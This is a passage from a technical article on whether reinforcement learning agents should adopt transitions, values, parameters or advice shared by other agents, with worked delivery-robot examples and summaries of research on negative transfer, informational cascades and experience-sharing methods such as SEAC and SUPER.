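# Whether learning agents should adopt information shared by other agents

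## What do learning agents share, and what does it mean to adopt it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect the most reward. Trial and error is slow, but agents that learn at the same time can speed it up by sharing what they have seen, done or worked out. Researchers have studied this since the early 1990s, at first with simulated hunters on a grid and recently with language models. The shared information, however, may be false, out of date, or right for the sender but wrong for the receiver.

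Adoption means letting shared information change the receiver's action, memory, training data or parameters. Suppose hospital delivery robot A, the sender, finds the east corridor blocked and tells robot B, the receiver, which is about to go that way. B could adopt this information by taking a detour this once, by adding A's failed trip to its own training data and continuing to train on it, or by copying all of A's estimates of how good each route is. If the obstacle was a cleaning cart that left after five minutes, B loses about a minute by taking the detour once, but either of the other choices might make it avoid a clear corridor for weeks.

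### The parts of a learner

The risk to B depends on which part of B the message affects. In their textbook chapter *Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sen and Weiss describe the standard parts of a learning agent. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (a single number) and moves to the next state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The agent aims for a large sum of rewards over time, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

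Many agents learn a policy by way of action values, or Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known method, corrects this estimate after every step. If the action brought reward r and led to state s′, then

Q(s, a) ← (1 − β) Q(s, a) + β [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate β sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The gap between the bracket and the old Q(s, a) is the temporal-difference error, or TD error: how much better or worse the step turned out than the agent's estimate.

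Suppose B stands at a junction and values the corridor at 8 and the detour at 5, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Robot A's record of its failed trip shows that it took the corridor from the junction, received a reward of −2 for lost time, and ended up back at the junction. Such a record of state, action, reward and next state is called a transition. When B learns from it, the bracket comes to −2 + 0.9 × 8 = 5.2 and the TD error is −2.8. The corridor's value drops to 6.6, which is still higher than the detour's, so B still prefers the corridor.

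Agents can store Q-values in a table when the problem is small. For large problems, they use a neural network to compute the Q-values, and the network's parameters replace the table. Agents that use a network often keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly for training.

Whether B can learn from A's transitions also depends on B's learning method. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from experience another policy produced. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whichever action A took next. On-policy methods estimate how good the current policy is from that policy's own behaviour, so they need a correction before they can use another policy's data. However, the classic proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that values are stored in a table, that the environment's rules stay the same, and that the agent keeps trying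 every action in every state. The proof therefore does not cover environments that change, such as one where a corridor that was blocked yesterday is clear today.

Finally, B's observation is partial. Its sensors do not reach around the corner, so two situations that call for different actions can look identical to it. In *Cooperative Information Sharing to Improve Distributed Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dutta, Jennings and Moreau (2005) argue for sharing because of this limit. Agents that each see only part of the environment need information from one another to estimate the rest. They add that in a changing environment, the quality of these estimates depends on how accurate and timely the messages are.

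### One blocked corridor, six kinds of message

Robot A can put its discovery into several forms, and they reach different parts of B.

| What A sends | In the corridor case | What adoption changes in B | How B can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | Barrier at the east door now | B's picture of the present state | B's next look replaces it |
| Advised action | Take the detour | One action | The advice lapses after the step, though B may learn from the trip that followed |
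| Recorded transition | Junction, corridor, −2, junction | The replay buffer, and every update that draws on it | B can delete the record, but the updates remain |
| Value estimate | The corridor is worth 2 | One or more Q-values | B's own trips correct it, if B still makes them |
| Network parameters | A's whole network | Potentially every later decision | B can restore a saved copy and lose what it has learned since |
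| Reward | A's lost time counts against B as well | What B is trying to achieve | B must relearn the values it built on the old total |

Repeated updates can make the transition harmful, even though it looks harmless next to the parameters and was harmless after one update. A replay buffer returns the same record many times. The second time B draws it, the corridor's value falls from 6.6 to about 5.3, and the third time to about 4.0, below the detour's 5. B has now changed its route because of one event it never saw, and unless it sometimes explores the corridor, it won't find out that the corridor is clear. This example exaggerates the effect, because real learning rates are usually much smaller and B's own successful trips would raise the corridor's value. Still, deleting the record at this point would not restore that value to 8.

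Adopting parameters can damage more of B's estimates. The simplest way to adopt them is a weighted average, in which B's new value is (1 − w) times its own plus w times A's, where the mixing weight w is a number from 0 to 1. If w = 0.5 and A's estimate for the corridor is 2, B's estimate drops from 8 to 5. The same averaging applies to every other entry in the table. If A has never visited the loading dock, its value there is still the starting value of 0, and B's well-founded 6 for the dock becomes 3. With a table, B could avoid this by averaging only the corridor entry. In a neural network, each parameter usually affects the values of many states, so B has no simple way to adopt A's estimate for the corridor without also moving its own estimate for the dock toward A's uninformed one.

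In his doctoral thesis, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castagna (2025) similarly distinguishes transfer that influences an agent's choice of action from transfer that influences the learned weight of an action. He also separates offline transfer, which happens only at the start of training, from online transfer, which continues throughout. An agent that adopts bad information at the start has the rest of its training to recover from it. Online transfer can also introduce bad information late, after the agent's policy has become better than the sender's.

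How much work the receiver does also matters. Sen and Weiss rank learning methods by effort, from rote learning, where the learner takes in knowledge directly, without inference, through taking advice and learning from examples, up to discovery. Copying parameters is rote learning. It takes B almost no work and gives B little chance to notice that something does not fit.

Unlike other shared information, shared rewards change B's goal as well as its estimates. They can make A's delays count against B, which may be why a team shares them. But they also make what Sen and Weiss call the inter-agent credit-assignment problem harder, because when the team's total reward changes, B cannot tell from the total whose action was responsible.

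### Tan's hunters

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) reported the first experiment to compare several of these forms. Tan asked whether cooperating learners would outperform the same number of learners that did not communicate, and what the drawbacks would be. He wrote that nobody had yet made this comparison.

Tan's hunters chase prey that move at random on a grid. A hunter can move up, down, left or right, and it sees the relative position of the nearest prey if that prey is within a visual field of limited depth. It receives a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move. The hunters use tabular Q-learning. During training they choose actions at random, favoring those with higher values. In the tests afterwards they always take the action with the highest value. Tan counted the steps to a capture in both phases.

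He began with sensations, or current observations. A hunter received reports from a scout that moved at random and could not catch prey. The hunter used the scout's report only when it saw no prey itself. It caught prey in fewer steps than a hunter without a scout, and the advantage grew with the scout's range of vision, though for one scout the gain in training was not statistically significant.

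Then Tan let two hunters scout for each other, and the result depended on how far they could see. With the longest range, they beat two independent hunters in training and in the tests. With the middle range, they were level in training and ahead in the tests. With the shortest range, they did worse than independent hunters in training and no better in the tests. Tan attributes this to short-sighted hunters being unable to stay near a prey long enough for their partners to learn to catch up with it. The reports were accurate, but they broke off too soon for the receiver to learn anything from them, and they gave it more situations to learn about. The result is modest, since it comes from one task and the handicap had gone by the end of training, but it shows that a message can be accurate and still not be worth having.

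Tan tested the sharing of policies and episodes with two hunters that pursued one prey and did not share sensations. In one version, both hunters used and updated a single policy. In another, each kept its own policy, and they averaged the two every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third, a hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the full sequence of sensations, actions and rewards, which the partner replayed to update its own table. Hunters in all three versions learned faster than independent hunters, but Tan found no conclusive evidence that any version was better than the others. The best interval for averaging depended on the hunters' range of vision. Two novices learned fastest when they received episodes from an expert, a hunter programmed to take the shortest path to the prey.

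The hunters that shared policies or episodes learned faster than independent hunters but ended at the same level of skill, whereas the longer-sighted hunters that scouted for each other had stayed ahead after training. Tan also tried joint tasks, in which both hunters had to be at or next to the prey, and cooperation raised the final level there too. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters often went after different ones and failed. Hunters that could see each other learned more slowly than independent hunters at first, because a partner's position multiplies the number of states to learn about, but later overtook them. Hunters that also exchanged sensations were even slower at first but performed best by the end.

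These conditions favor sharing, because the hunters were alike, had the same goal and sent honest reports, so nearly everything one of them learned was right for the other. In *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Berenji and Vengerov tested Tan's common policy in a less favorable setting, a 20-by-20 grid on which ten opportunities of different worth kept appearing and expiring, and the agents had to learn which ones to pursue. According to an earlier result by Whitehead, K agents learning together for N steps in a fully observable world can at best match one agent that learns for K × N steps. When each agent had its own copy of the grid, the agents that shared a policy did better than this limit, and their lead grew as they could observe less of the relevant information.

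Agents with a common policy did much worse than independent ones when they were placed in the same world. Berenji and Vengerov then paired each agent with a counterpart in a parallel world, and sharing a policy helped again. They attribute the earlier result to lost diversity, because agents that learn one policy pursue the same opportunities, and in a single world only one of them can take each. That seems right, and it means that B cannot judge A's policy only by how well it serves A, but must also consider whether the two robots are competing for the same lift.

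### Where selection can happen

The sender can choose what to send. It knows what it saw and when, and sending less saves bandwidth. Tan's hunters did this crudely by passing on only episodes that ended in a capture. Dutta and colleagues tested a more deliberate rule in a simulated telephone network, where each agent could observe the free capacity of its own node. Agents shared this information only after they had finished handling a call, and only with the others that had worked on it. The rate of connected calls rose by up to 60% over the benchmark methods, with as little as a quarter of the messages. When Dutta and colleagues instead had every agent broadcast every change to all the others, on a single machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, the program ran out of memory on the smallest network under the lightest load. A sender usually lacks knowledge of the receiver. For example, robot A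 does not know whether B needs to use the east corridor or already has a newer report.

The receiver can use a rule, called a filter, to choose what to accept. The hunter that consulted its scout only when it saw no prey used a very simple filter. Tan suggested, but did not test, having an agent adopt its partner's decision only where it lacked confidence in its own. Castagna's method goes further by having the receiver pick both the source and the items that fill gaps in its knowledge. A receiver has access to its own goal, its policy and a rough measure of its confidence. However, it must judge the message using the same estimates it is trying to improve, and these are least accurate where it most needs help.

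The receiver can also choose how much weight to give what it has accepted. A filter only accepts or discards an item, while a mixing weight allows anything in between. Suppose A's estimate for the corridor is 2 and B's is 8, with the detour at 5. If B gives A's estimate a weight of w = 0.1, its own estimate for the corridor drops to 7.4 and it keeps its route. B changes route only if w is above 0.5. A low weight therefore protects B against a single bad message, but much less against repetition. If the same estimate arrives seven times and B blends it in at 0.1 each time, the corridor ends up at about 4.9 and B takes the detour, unless it can recognise the seven messages as one.

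## How can shared information make a learner worse?

Researchers call it negative transfer when a learner does worse with outside knowledge than it would have without it. False messages can cause it, but so can messages that are true, recent and sent by an expert.

### One false reward

Consider a learner with two actions, A and B, where each try ends at once with a reward. There is no next state, so the Q-learning update only mixes the old value with the new reward. A always earns 1 and B always earns 0.5. The agent has learned both values correctly, and its learning rate is 0.1. Then a partner with a faulty sensor sends a record in which A earned −10. The update gives

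0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

and the agent switches to B, because 0.5 is more than −0.1.

Each further try of A earns 1 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap between that reward and the agent's estimate of A. The gap starts at 1.1 and must fall below 0.5 before A overtakes B, which takes 8 tries. The agent now prefers B and tries A only when it explores, so it would never recover without exploring. If it explores on 10% of its steps and picks at random between the two actions, it takes A on one step in 20, so 8 tries take about 160 steps. It takes B on about 152 of those steps and earns 0.5 less than A would have earned on each, a loss of 76 in total. An agent that already preferred A would lose only about 4 to exploration over the same period.

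A record that overstates an action's reward does much less damage here than one that understates it, because the agent keeps trying an action it overrates and avoids one it underrates. If the faulty record had shown B earning +10, B's value would have risen to 1.45 and the agent would still have switched to B. But it would then have taken B on 19 steps out of 20, earned 0.5 each time, and returned to A after 7 tries of B, which take between 7 and 8 steps on average.

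Noise can have the same effect even when the sensor works correctly. If A does cost 10 once in a thousand tries, and the partner happens to send the record of that try, the receiver loses the same 160 steps. This is more likely when the sender shares only unusual events.

### Why an ideal agent would lose nothing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal Bayesian agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

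The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average worth of the act's outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks they are. If it chooses now, it must pick one act for all cases. If it looks first, it can pick the best act for each finding E. Writing EU(a | E) for the expected utility of act a after finding E, the proof comes down to

Σ P(E) max EU(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) EU(a | E)

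where the sums run over the possible findings and the maxima over the acts. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent could always ignore the finding and take the act it would have taken anyway.

Suppose robot B thinks the corridor is clear with probability 0.7. The corridor is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the detour is worth 6 either way. Without a report, B takes the corridor and expects 7. Robot A then reports on the corridor and is right 90% of the time. If A reports "clear", the corridor is worth about 9.5 on average, so B takes it. If A reports "blocked", the corridor is worth only about 2.1, so B takes the detour. B's expected value rises to 8.34. If B knew that A's reports were random, B would ignore them and still expect 7. If B knew that A was wrong 90% of the time, B could reverse every report and expect 8.34 again.

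A robot that believes every report does worse. If the reports are coin flips, it takes the corridor half the time, for an average of 7, and the detour half the time, for 6. Its overall average of 6.5 is lower than it was without reports. So the ideal agent is protected because it knows how reliable the sender is. Good's result concerns what the agent expects by its own probabilities. If B wrongly believes that A is right 90% of the time when A is guessing, B expects 8.34 but gets 6.5 on average.

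In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz lists the proof's assumptions. The agent must revise its probabilities by conditioning on exactly what it has learned and then maximize expected utility, and the evidence must not change what any act is worth. He thinks the conclusion is false as usually stated. In one of his counterexamples, a reader choosing a crime novel can first find out who the villain is, and rationally prefers not to know. One can reply that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one, or that the spoiler had a hidden drawback. For delivery robots, though, the last assumption fails in an ordinary way. If A's report reaches nine robots and all nine take the detour, the detour is no longer worth 6. Berenji and Vengerov's agents lost reward in much the same way when they shared a policy in a single world.

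Learning agents break the other assumptions too:

- A Q-learner does not condition on evidence. It moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever arrives. An ideal agent that had seen A earn 1 a thousand times would suspect the sensor, whereas the Q-learner gives the record of −10 the same weight as any other.
- It counts the same record again whenever it draws it from the replay buffer. Conditioning twice on one fact changes nothing.
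- The evidence is not free, since it takes bandwidth, training time and room in the buffer that the agent's own experience could have filled.
- What the agent learns now changes what it will try later, and so what evidence it will see. An ideal agent would plan for this, but the agent in the example simply stopped trying A.

The theorem is still useful because it traces much of the harm to how the receiver handles information. A receiver with a better idea of where a message came from and what it was worth could avoid much of it.

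### True reports that mislead

A report can become false after the sender makes it. *Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Decentralized Communication and Coordination* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents on a grid where obstacles appear over time. Agent 3 passes through a free cell, and an obstacle later appears there. Agent 3 has not been back when it meets the other two, so it tells them the cell is free. If B receives an outdated report that a corridor is clear, it discovers the obstacle on its next trip. An outdated warning lasts longer, for the same reason as a false one.

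In the same example, agents 1 and 2 are heading for one goal and agent 3 for another. A robot that serves the kitchen is right to learn a high value for the service lift, but a robot bound for radiology may only lose time by taking it. Both robots can use the fact that a door is blocked, but a value estimate or a piece of advice depends on the sender's goal. Du and colleagues therefore let agents with the same goal exchange network parameters, while agents with different goals share only relevant observations and routes.

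Even an accurate record of events can mislead a learner if the robots' bodies differ. Suppose A is narrow and records that it drove through a half-open door. If B is twice as wide, the same action in the same place leaves it stuck, so the record describes a transition that B cannot make.

*ASALT* (2026), which presents a method for carrying learned behavior from one team task to another, includes experiments on such mismatches. One experiment transferred behavior from a battle between teams of three to one between teams of eight. The new team took over either only the actor, the network that picks actions, or also the critic, the network that estimates values. Taking over both made early learning faster and steadier, but taking over only the actor gave slightly better final performance. This small difference is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an old task's values can help a learner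 at first and hold it back later.

Mediocre behavior can also look better than it is, which can keep a learner from searching for something better. Suppose A always reaches the ward in six minutes by the service lift. B, which has learned nothing yet, copies the route and does well from the first day. A covered walkway would take four minutes, but B has little reason to look for it because the copied route is reliable.

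*Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor, 2016) measures the effect of a teacher's advice using regret, the reward an agent misses by not following the best possible policy. It defines ρ as the teacher's regret divided by that of a comparison policy, such as the student's own. Transfer is negative when ρ is above 1. If the student follows the teacher with weight β, the paper's upper limit on the student's regret is multiplied by 1 − β + ρβ. With β = 0.5, a teacher with ρ = 0.2 cuts the limit to 60%, while one with ρ = 3 doubles it. Doubling the limit weakens the guarantee but does not prove that the student will do worse. In experiments on three small tasks, however, students with random teachers, or with teachers that always recommended the worst action, did worse than a student without advice. They could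 still reach optimal behavior because the method phases the advice out.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that even high-quality knowledge can cause negative transfer if the student can outperform the teacher. A fixed teacher keeps making the same mistakes while a student improves. Suppose the teacher misses 0.1 of reward on every step, and a student learning alone has missed a total of about 2√T after T steps. Missed reward, or regret, typically grows roughly with √T for good learning methods, including the one Zhan and colleagues use. After 100 steps the teacher has missed 10 and the student 20, so ρ, the teacher's regret divided by the student's, is 0.5 and the advice is worth having. After 400 steps both have missed 40. After 10,000 steps the teacher has missed 1,000 and the student 200, so ρ is 5.

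### Data the receiver would never have produced

A learner can fail even on true, current data that an agent of the same design collected for the same goal. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes an experiment based on a 1963 study, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one whose movements shaped that input learned to see properly. In the 2021 experiment, an active agent played Atari video games and learned from the results. A passive agent with the same kind of network trained on the same records in the same order, but it started from different random parameters and played only when tested. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for the active one. After 100 million training steps, the two agents preferred different actions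 in more than 75% of states on average.

The active agent usually takes the action it considers best, so its records contain little about the other actions. The passive agent's network must still produce values for those actions. It extrapolates from the data it has, and some values come out much too high. When the active agent overestimates an action's value, it tries the action, earns less than it expected and corrects the value. The passive agent makes different mistakes, and the active agent's records seldom contain the tries that would correct them. The passive agent therefore doesn't get the quick correction that protected the two-action learner from false praise.

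Ostrovski and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Agents usually compute part of each training target from their own value estimates, so errors could compound. But when the researchers gave the passive agent its partner's targets, the gap closed only a little. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse. The researchers also copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data the original continued to generate. The copy started with near-optimal play and learned from data generated by its own starting policy, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

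The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own experience, and it disappeared when half did. Tan's hunters benefited from an expert's episodes, but they had two advantages over the passive agents. They stored their values in a table, which does not extrapolate, and they kept hunting for themselves.

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then practice inside it. They compared active and passive agents on 31 tasks, including simulated walking, handling objects and simple games. In a small maze, the places along the active agent's final route appeared in its records a median of 650 times. A passive agent trained on the same records failed to reach the goal, and the places along its route appeared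 a median of 54.5 times. Practice inside the model had led the passive agent to places where the model's predictions were poor, and each bad prediction could take it further off course.

Chen and colleagues found that passive agents trained only on expert data, taken from the second half of the active agent's training, did worse than those trained on its whole history. An expert seldom visits the places where a novice ends up after a mistake, so its records contain little about how to get back. Data from an agent that had explored more widely helped, though on hard tasks pure exploration produced too many records of irrelevant places. Adding about 10% of self-generated data brought passive agents back to the active agent's level in most of the cases shown. An agent that collected its own data only when its predictions became unusually poor needed less than 6% self-generated data on average.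 Some tasks needed none, so passive agents often do worse, but not always.

These passive agents had no experience of their own, whereas agents that share usually have some. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied groups whose members all explore and train on their pooled data. Individual members could do significantly worse than a single agent trained in the ordinary way. Lin and colleagues attribute this to each member generating only a small share of the data and learning inefficiently from the rest. A larger replay buffer did not reliably help. In principle, a receiver can reweight each record by how likely its own policy was to produce it, though these weights can be very unstable.

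This also explains how receiving too many records can hurt a learner. If nine partners each send as many records as the receiver collects, only a tenth of its data is its own. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports an experiment with one to ten agents that limited the number of records per transfer but not the total an agent could receive. The median number of episodes needed to complete the task was 254 for a lone agent, 111 with two agents, 99 with four and 123 with ten. Ten agents still needed only about half as many episodes as one, so the volume reduced the benefit of sharing without making it harmful. The paper's conjecture is that records from other agents increase exploration, and that beyond some point more exploration interferes with learning.

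### How much weight a biased source deserves

The receiver therefore needs some of its own data and can often use some of the sender's. *Optimal Model Averaging* (Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues, 2021) works out the best mixture for the simplest case, in which an agent estimates a single average.

Suppose B wants to know its average travel time through the corridor. It has n trips of its own and A offers m trips. Individual times vary with variance s² for both robots, and A, which has a different motor, differs from B by b minutes on average. This difference is the bias. B's own average has an expected squared error of s²/n. A's average, taken as an estimate of B's time, has an expected squared error of s²/m + b². More trips by A reduce the first term but not the second. If B gives A's average a weight of w, and the two sets of trips are independent, the expected squared error of the mixture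 is

(1 − w)² s²/n + w² (s²/m + b²)

The error is smallest where its slope in w is zero:

−2(1 − w) s²/n + 2w (s²/m + b²) = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (s²/n) / (s²/n + s²/m + b²)

This is B's own expected error divided by the sum of both robots' expected errors. With s² = 1, m = 100 and b = 0.5, the results vary with B's experience as follows.

| B's own trips (n) | Error alone | Error if all trips count equally | Best weight for A's average | Error at best weight |
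|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.04 | 0.0096 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.004 | 0.0010 |

With one trip of its own, B gains a great deal by treating A's trips as its own. With ten, doing so more than doubles B's error, although giving A's data the best weight would still cut the error by 28%. With a hundred, A's data are almost worthless to B, even at the best weight. As B's own average becomes more accurate, A's data can remove less error, while the bias in A's data stays the same size.

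Grimberg and colleagues also show that giving outside data any weight up to twice the best one beats using none, and any weight above that is worse than using none. When B has made ten trips, the limit is 0.56. Counting all trips equally gives A's average a weight of 100/110, or 0.91, which is well above the limit. A fixed weight is also risky because the limit falls as B makes more trips. A weight of 0.28 is ideal after ten trips, but after a hundred it makes B's error about two and a half times as large as it would be if B used only its own data.

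Some positive weight on A's average always helps, however large the bias, unless B's own estimate is already perfect. This matches Good's theorem, since an agent that knew s and b would never lose by listening. But B does not know b and can only estimate it from the gap between A's average and its own. In the ten-trip case, that estimate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 + 0.01), or 0.33, which is large compared with a bias of 0.5. Unlimited further trips by A would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.32, because nearly all of the noise comes from B's ten trips.

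Errors in estimating b can change w a lot. The denominator of the formula equals the expected squared gap between the two averages, so B might calculate it from the gap it observes. If that gap is one standard deviation too small, the formula gives a weight above 1, and B should apparently discard its own data. If it is one standard deviation too large, the weight is 0.14. To estimate b to within a standard deviation of 0.1, B would need at least 100 trips of its own, and by then the best weight is below 0.04, so A's data hardly matter.

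*Linear Speedup in Personalized Collaborative Learning* (2021) describes a method that corrects for a collaborator's bias, averaging estimates of that bias over time to reduce noise. This should work best when the bias changes slowly. Grimberg and colleagues leave open whether any receiver can reach the best possible error without knowing the bias and variances in advance. Their proof also covers only a single number, so it does not give the right weight for averaging two neural networks.

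### Errors that agents copy from each other

The formula assumes that A's data are independent of B's. If ten robots report that the corridor is blocked, the evidence is strong when each has looked, but no stronger than a single observation when nine are repeating the tenth. Agents can also lose this independence without repeating any message, just by watching what others do.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models agents that choose one after another. Suppose the agents are robots choosing between an east and a west route, each equally likely at the start to be the better one. Each robot receives a private signal that is right two times out of three, and sees which routes the earlier robots chose but not their signals. Every robot reasons correctly and flips a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

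The first robot follows its signal. The second robot goes the same way if its own signal agrees with the first robot's choice, and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose both went east and the third robot's signal points west. The first robot must have had an east signal, and the second probably had one too, so the probability that east is better is still 5/9. The third robot therefore goes east whatever its signal is, and its choice gives later robots no new information. Every later robot is in the same position and also goes east. This is an informational cascade, in which agents rationally ignore their own observations.

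The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices. Suppose east really is better.

- Both robots go east with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both go west with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They split with probability 2/9. Their choices then cancel out, and the next two robots start afresh.

Right and wrong cascades therefore occur in a ratio of 5 to 2, so the robots settle on the wrong route with probability 2/7, or about 29%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten robots is below 0.1%.

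A robot that used only its own signal would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying slightly helps the average robot, and each one is right to do it. But the group does much worse than it could. If 101 robots pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Copying also makes the robots err together. Among 100 robots that each followed their own signal, about 67 would take the better route and could discover how good it was. In a wrong cascade, almost none take that route, which is especially bad for agents that learn by trial and error.

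Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a version in which agents see their predecessors' signals instead of their choices. Every signal then adds to what the group knows, even when the agent that received it acts against it, and a long enough run of contrary signals changes the group's choice. This is a reason for the delivery robots to send "barrier at the east door" and not only "take the detour".

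The later review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that cascades are certain only under suitable conditions, and that researchers have since tested the theory with fully and imperfectly rational agents. In laboratory versions of the game, people often follow their own signal when the theory predicts they will copy others, and so break cascades that should have lasted.

Cascades are also fragile in theory, because they rest on so little evidence. The lecture notes *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* give an example in which signals are right 90% of the time and, after 100 choices, there is a 5% chance that the better option has changed. The group then reverses its behavior with a probability of more than 9%, so many of its reversals happen when nothing has changed. Because cascades are fragile, wrong ones can also be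 corrected. If there is always some chance that a new, independent public signal will arrive before the next choice, the group eventually settles on the right option. It would be enough for one of the robots to occasionally broadcast what it saw, even while it followed the others.

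## Which of another agent's experiences are worth learning from?

The simplest way to share recorded transitions is to send all of them to every agent. This raised performance a great deal in one set of experiments and had no effect in another. Agents can instead filter the transitions, and the filters differ mainly in whether they use the sender's estimates, the receiver's or both.

### Sharing everything

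In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) trained every agent on every other agent's transitions. Their method, SEAC, builds on actor-critic learning, in which training makes the actor network more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than the critic network predicted.

Actor-critic learning of this kind is on-policy, so a partner's data need a correction. SEAC multiplies the effect of each partner's record by an importance weight:

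weight = (probability that the receiver would take the action) / (probability with which the sender took it)

If the sender takes the detour 40% of the time at some junction and the receiver would take it 20% of the time, the sender's records contain the detour twice as often as the receiver's own would, and a weight of 0.5 corrects for this. The weight adjusts for the choice of action but not for how often the sender visits each place. If the sender spends most of its time in a wing that the receiver seldom enters, its records from there still count in full wherever the two would act alike.

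In SEAC, each agent adds the weighted updates from its partners' records to the update from its own. In a team of four, three quarters of the records come from others. SEAC uses the receiver's own critic to measure how surprising a partner's record is, so a record that the receiver could already predict hardly changes its actor.

Christianos and colleagues compared SEAC with agents that learned alone and with agents that trained one common policy on everybody's data. Most of the tasks had very sparse rewards, so an agent could wander for a long time before it earned anything. These are average scores over five runs:

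| Task | Learning alone | One common policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, reward only for joint captures | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, share of food collected on a 15-by-15 grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Small warehouse, deliveries by four robots | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Larger warehouse, deliveries by four robots | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

SEAC needed up to 70% fewer training steps, and sharing added less than 4% to the computing time. The common policy trained on as much data and did worse, so the gain did not come only from having more data. Sharing helped most where rewards were hard to find, and made no significant difference on the easiest foraging task.

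Christianos and colleagues think SEAC works partly because it keeps the agents at a similar level. Otherwise, in the warehouse, a robot that learns early takes all the deliveries, and the slower robots get no reward to learn from. Staying at a similar level would do little to help a receiver whose partners work somewhere else.

The method also assumes that the agents are interchangeable, meaning that two of them could swap places and the consequences and rewards would stay the same.

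An appendix repeats the experiment with Q-learning. Each agent drew its training data equally from all the agents' replay buffers, and the total amount of data was the same as without sharing. Sharing raised the average score significantly in a foraging task. In a warehouse task, it made the results less variable but hardly changed the average.

### Asking for what is missing

In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha first had agents choose at random which records to share. The agents learned Cart-Pole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They used deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. After each episode, or attempt at the task, two agents sent each other up to 128 records. They needed 318 episodes on average to master the task, the same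 as an agent without a partner.

Then the researchers let the receiver request the records it lacked. The receiver divides each of its four measurements, such as the pole's angle, into ranges, and counts its records for every combination of ranges and action. A combination with ten records or fewer counts as unexplored. The receiver sends its partner a map of the unexplored combinations, and the partner replies with a random selection of its records for them. With this method the agents needed 154 episodes, a cut of 51%. The limit on the number of records had not changed, so the improvement must come from the choice of records.

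Counting only works in small problems. With ten ranges per measurement, Cart-Pole has 20,000 combinations to count. A simulated soccer player may have 95 measurements, so it will almost never see the same combination twice.

The third method ranked records by the sender's TD error, on the theory that the receiver can learn from records the sender predicted poorly. The agents also used prioritized replay, which draws transitions with large TD errors more often during training. Agents learning alone with prioritized replay needed an average of 300 episodes to master the task. With sharing, the average rose to 460, and 26 of 100 agents had still not mastered it after 1,000 episodes, when the researchers stopped counting.

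The researchers suspect that the incoming records caused the problem because each one entered the buffer with top priority, and the steady stream kept the receiver from replaying its older experience. A full batch of 128 records is always a substantial addition, since an episode lasts at most 200 steps. When the sender used TD error to rank only the records that filled the receiver's gaps, the average fell to 207 episodes, with 5 failures. Selecting by the sender's TD error therefore did harm when it was the only criterion, while selecting for the receiver's gaps helped with or without it.

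### Relaying surprises

Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same signal and got much better results. Their method is called SUPER, for Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay. It repeats three steps:

1. Each agent acts for a few steps and stores the transitions in its own replay buffer.
2. It computes the TD error of each new transition from its own Q-values and sends those with the largest errors, positive or negative, to all the other agents. They add them straight to their buffers.
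3. Each agent draws a batch from its own buffer and trains on it.

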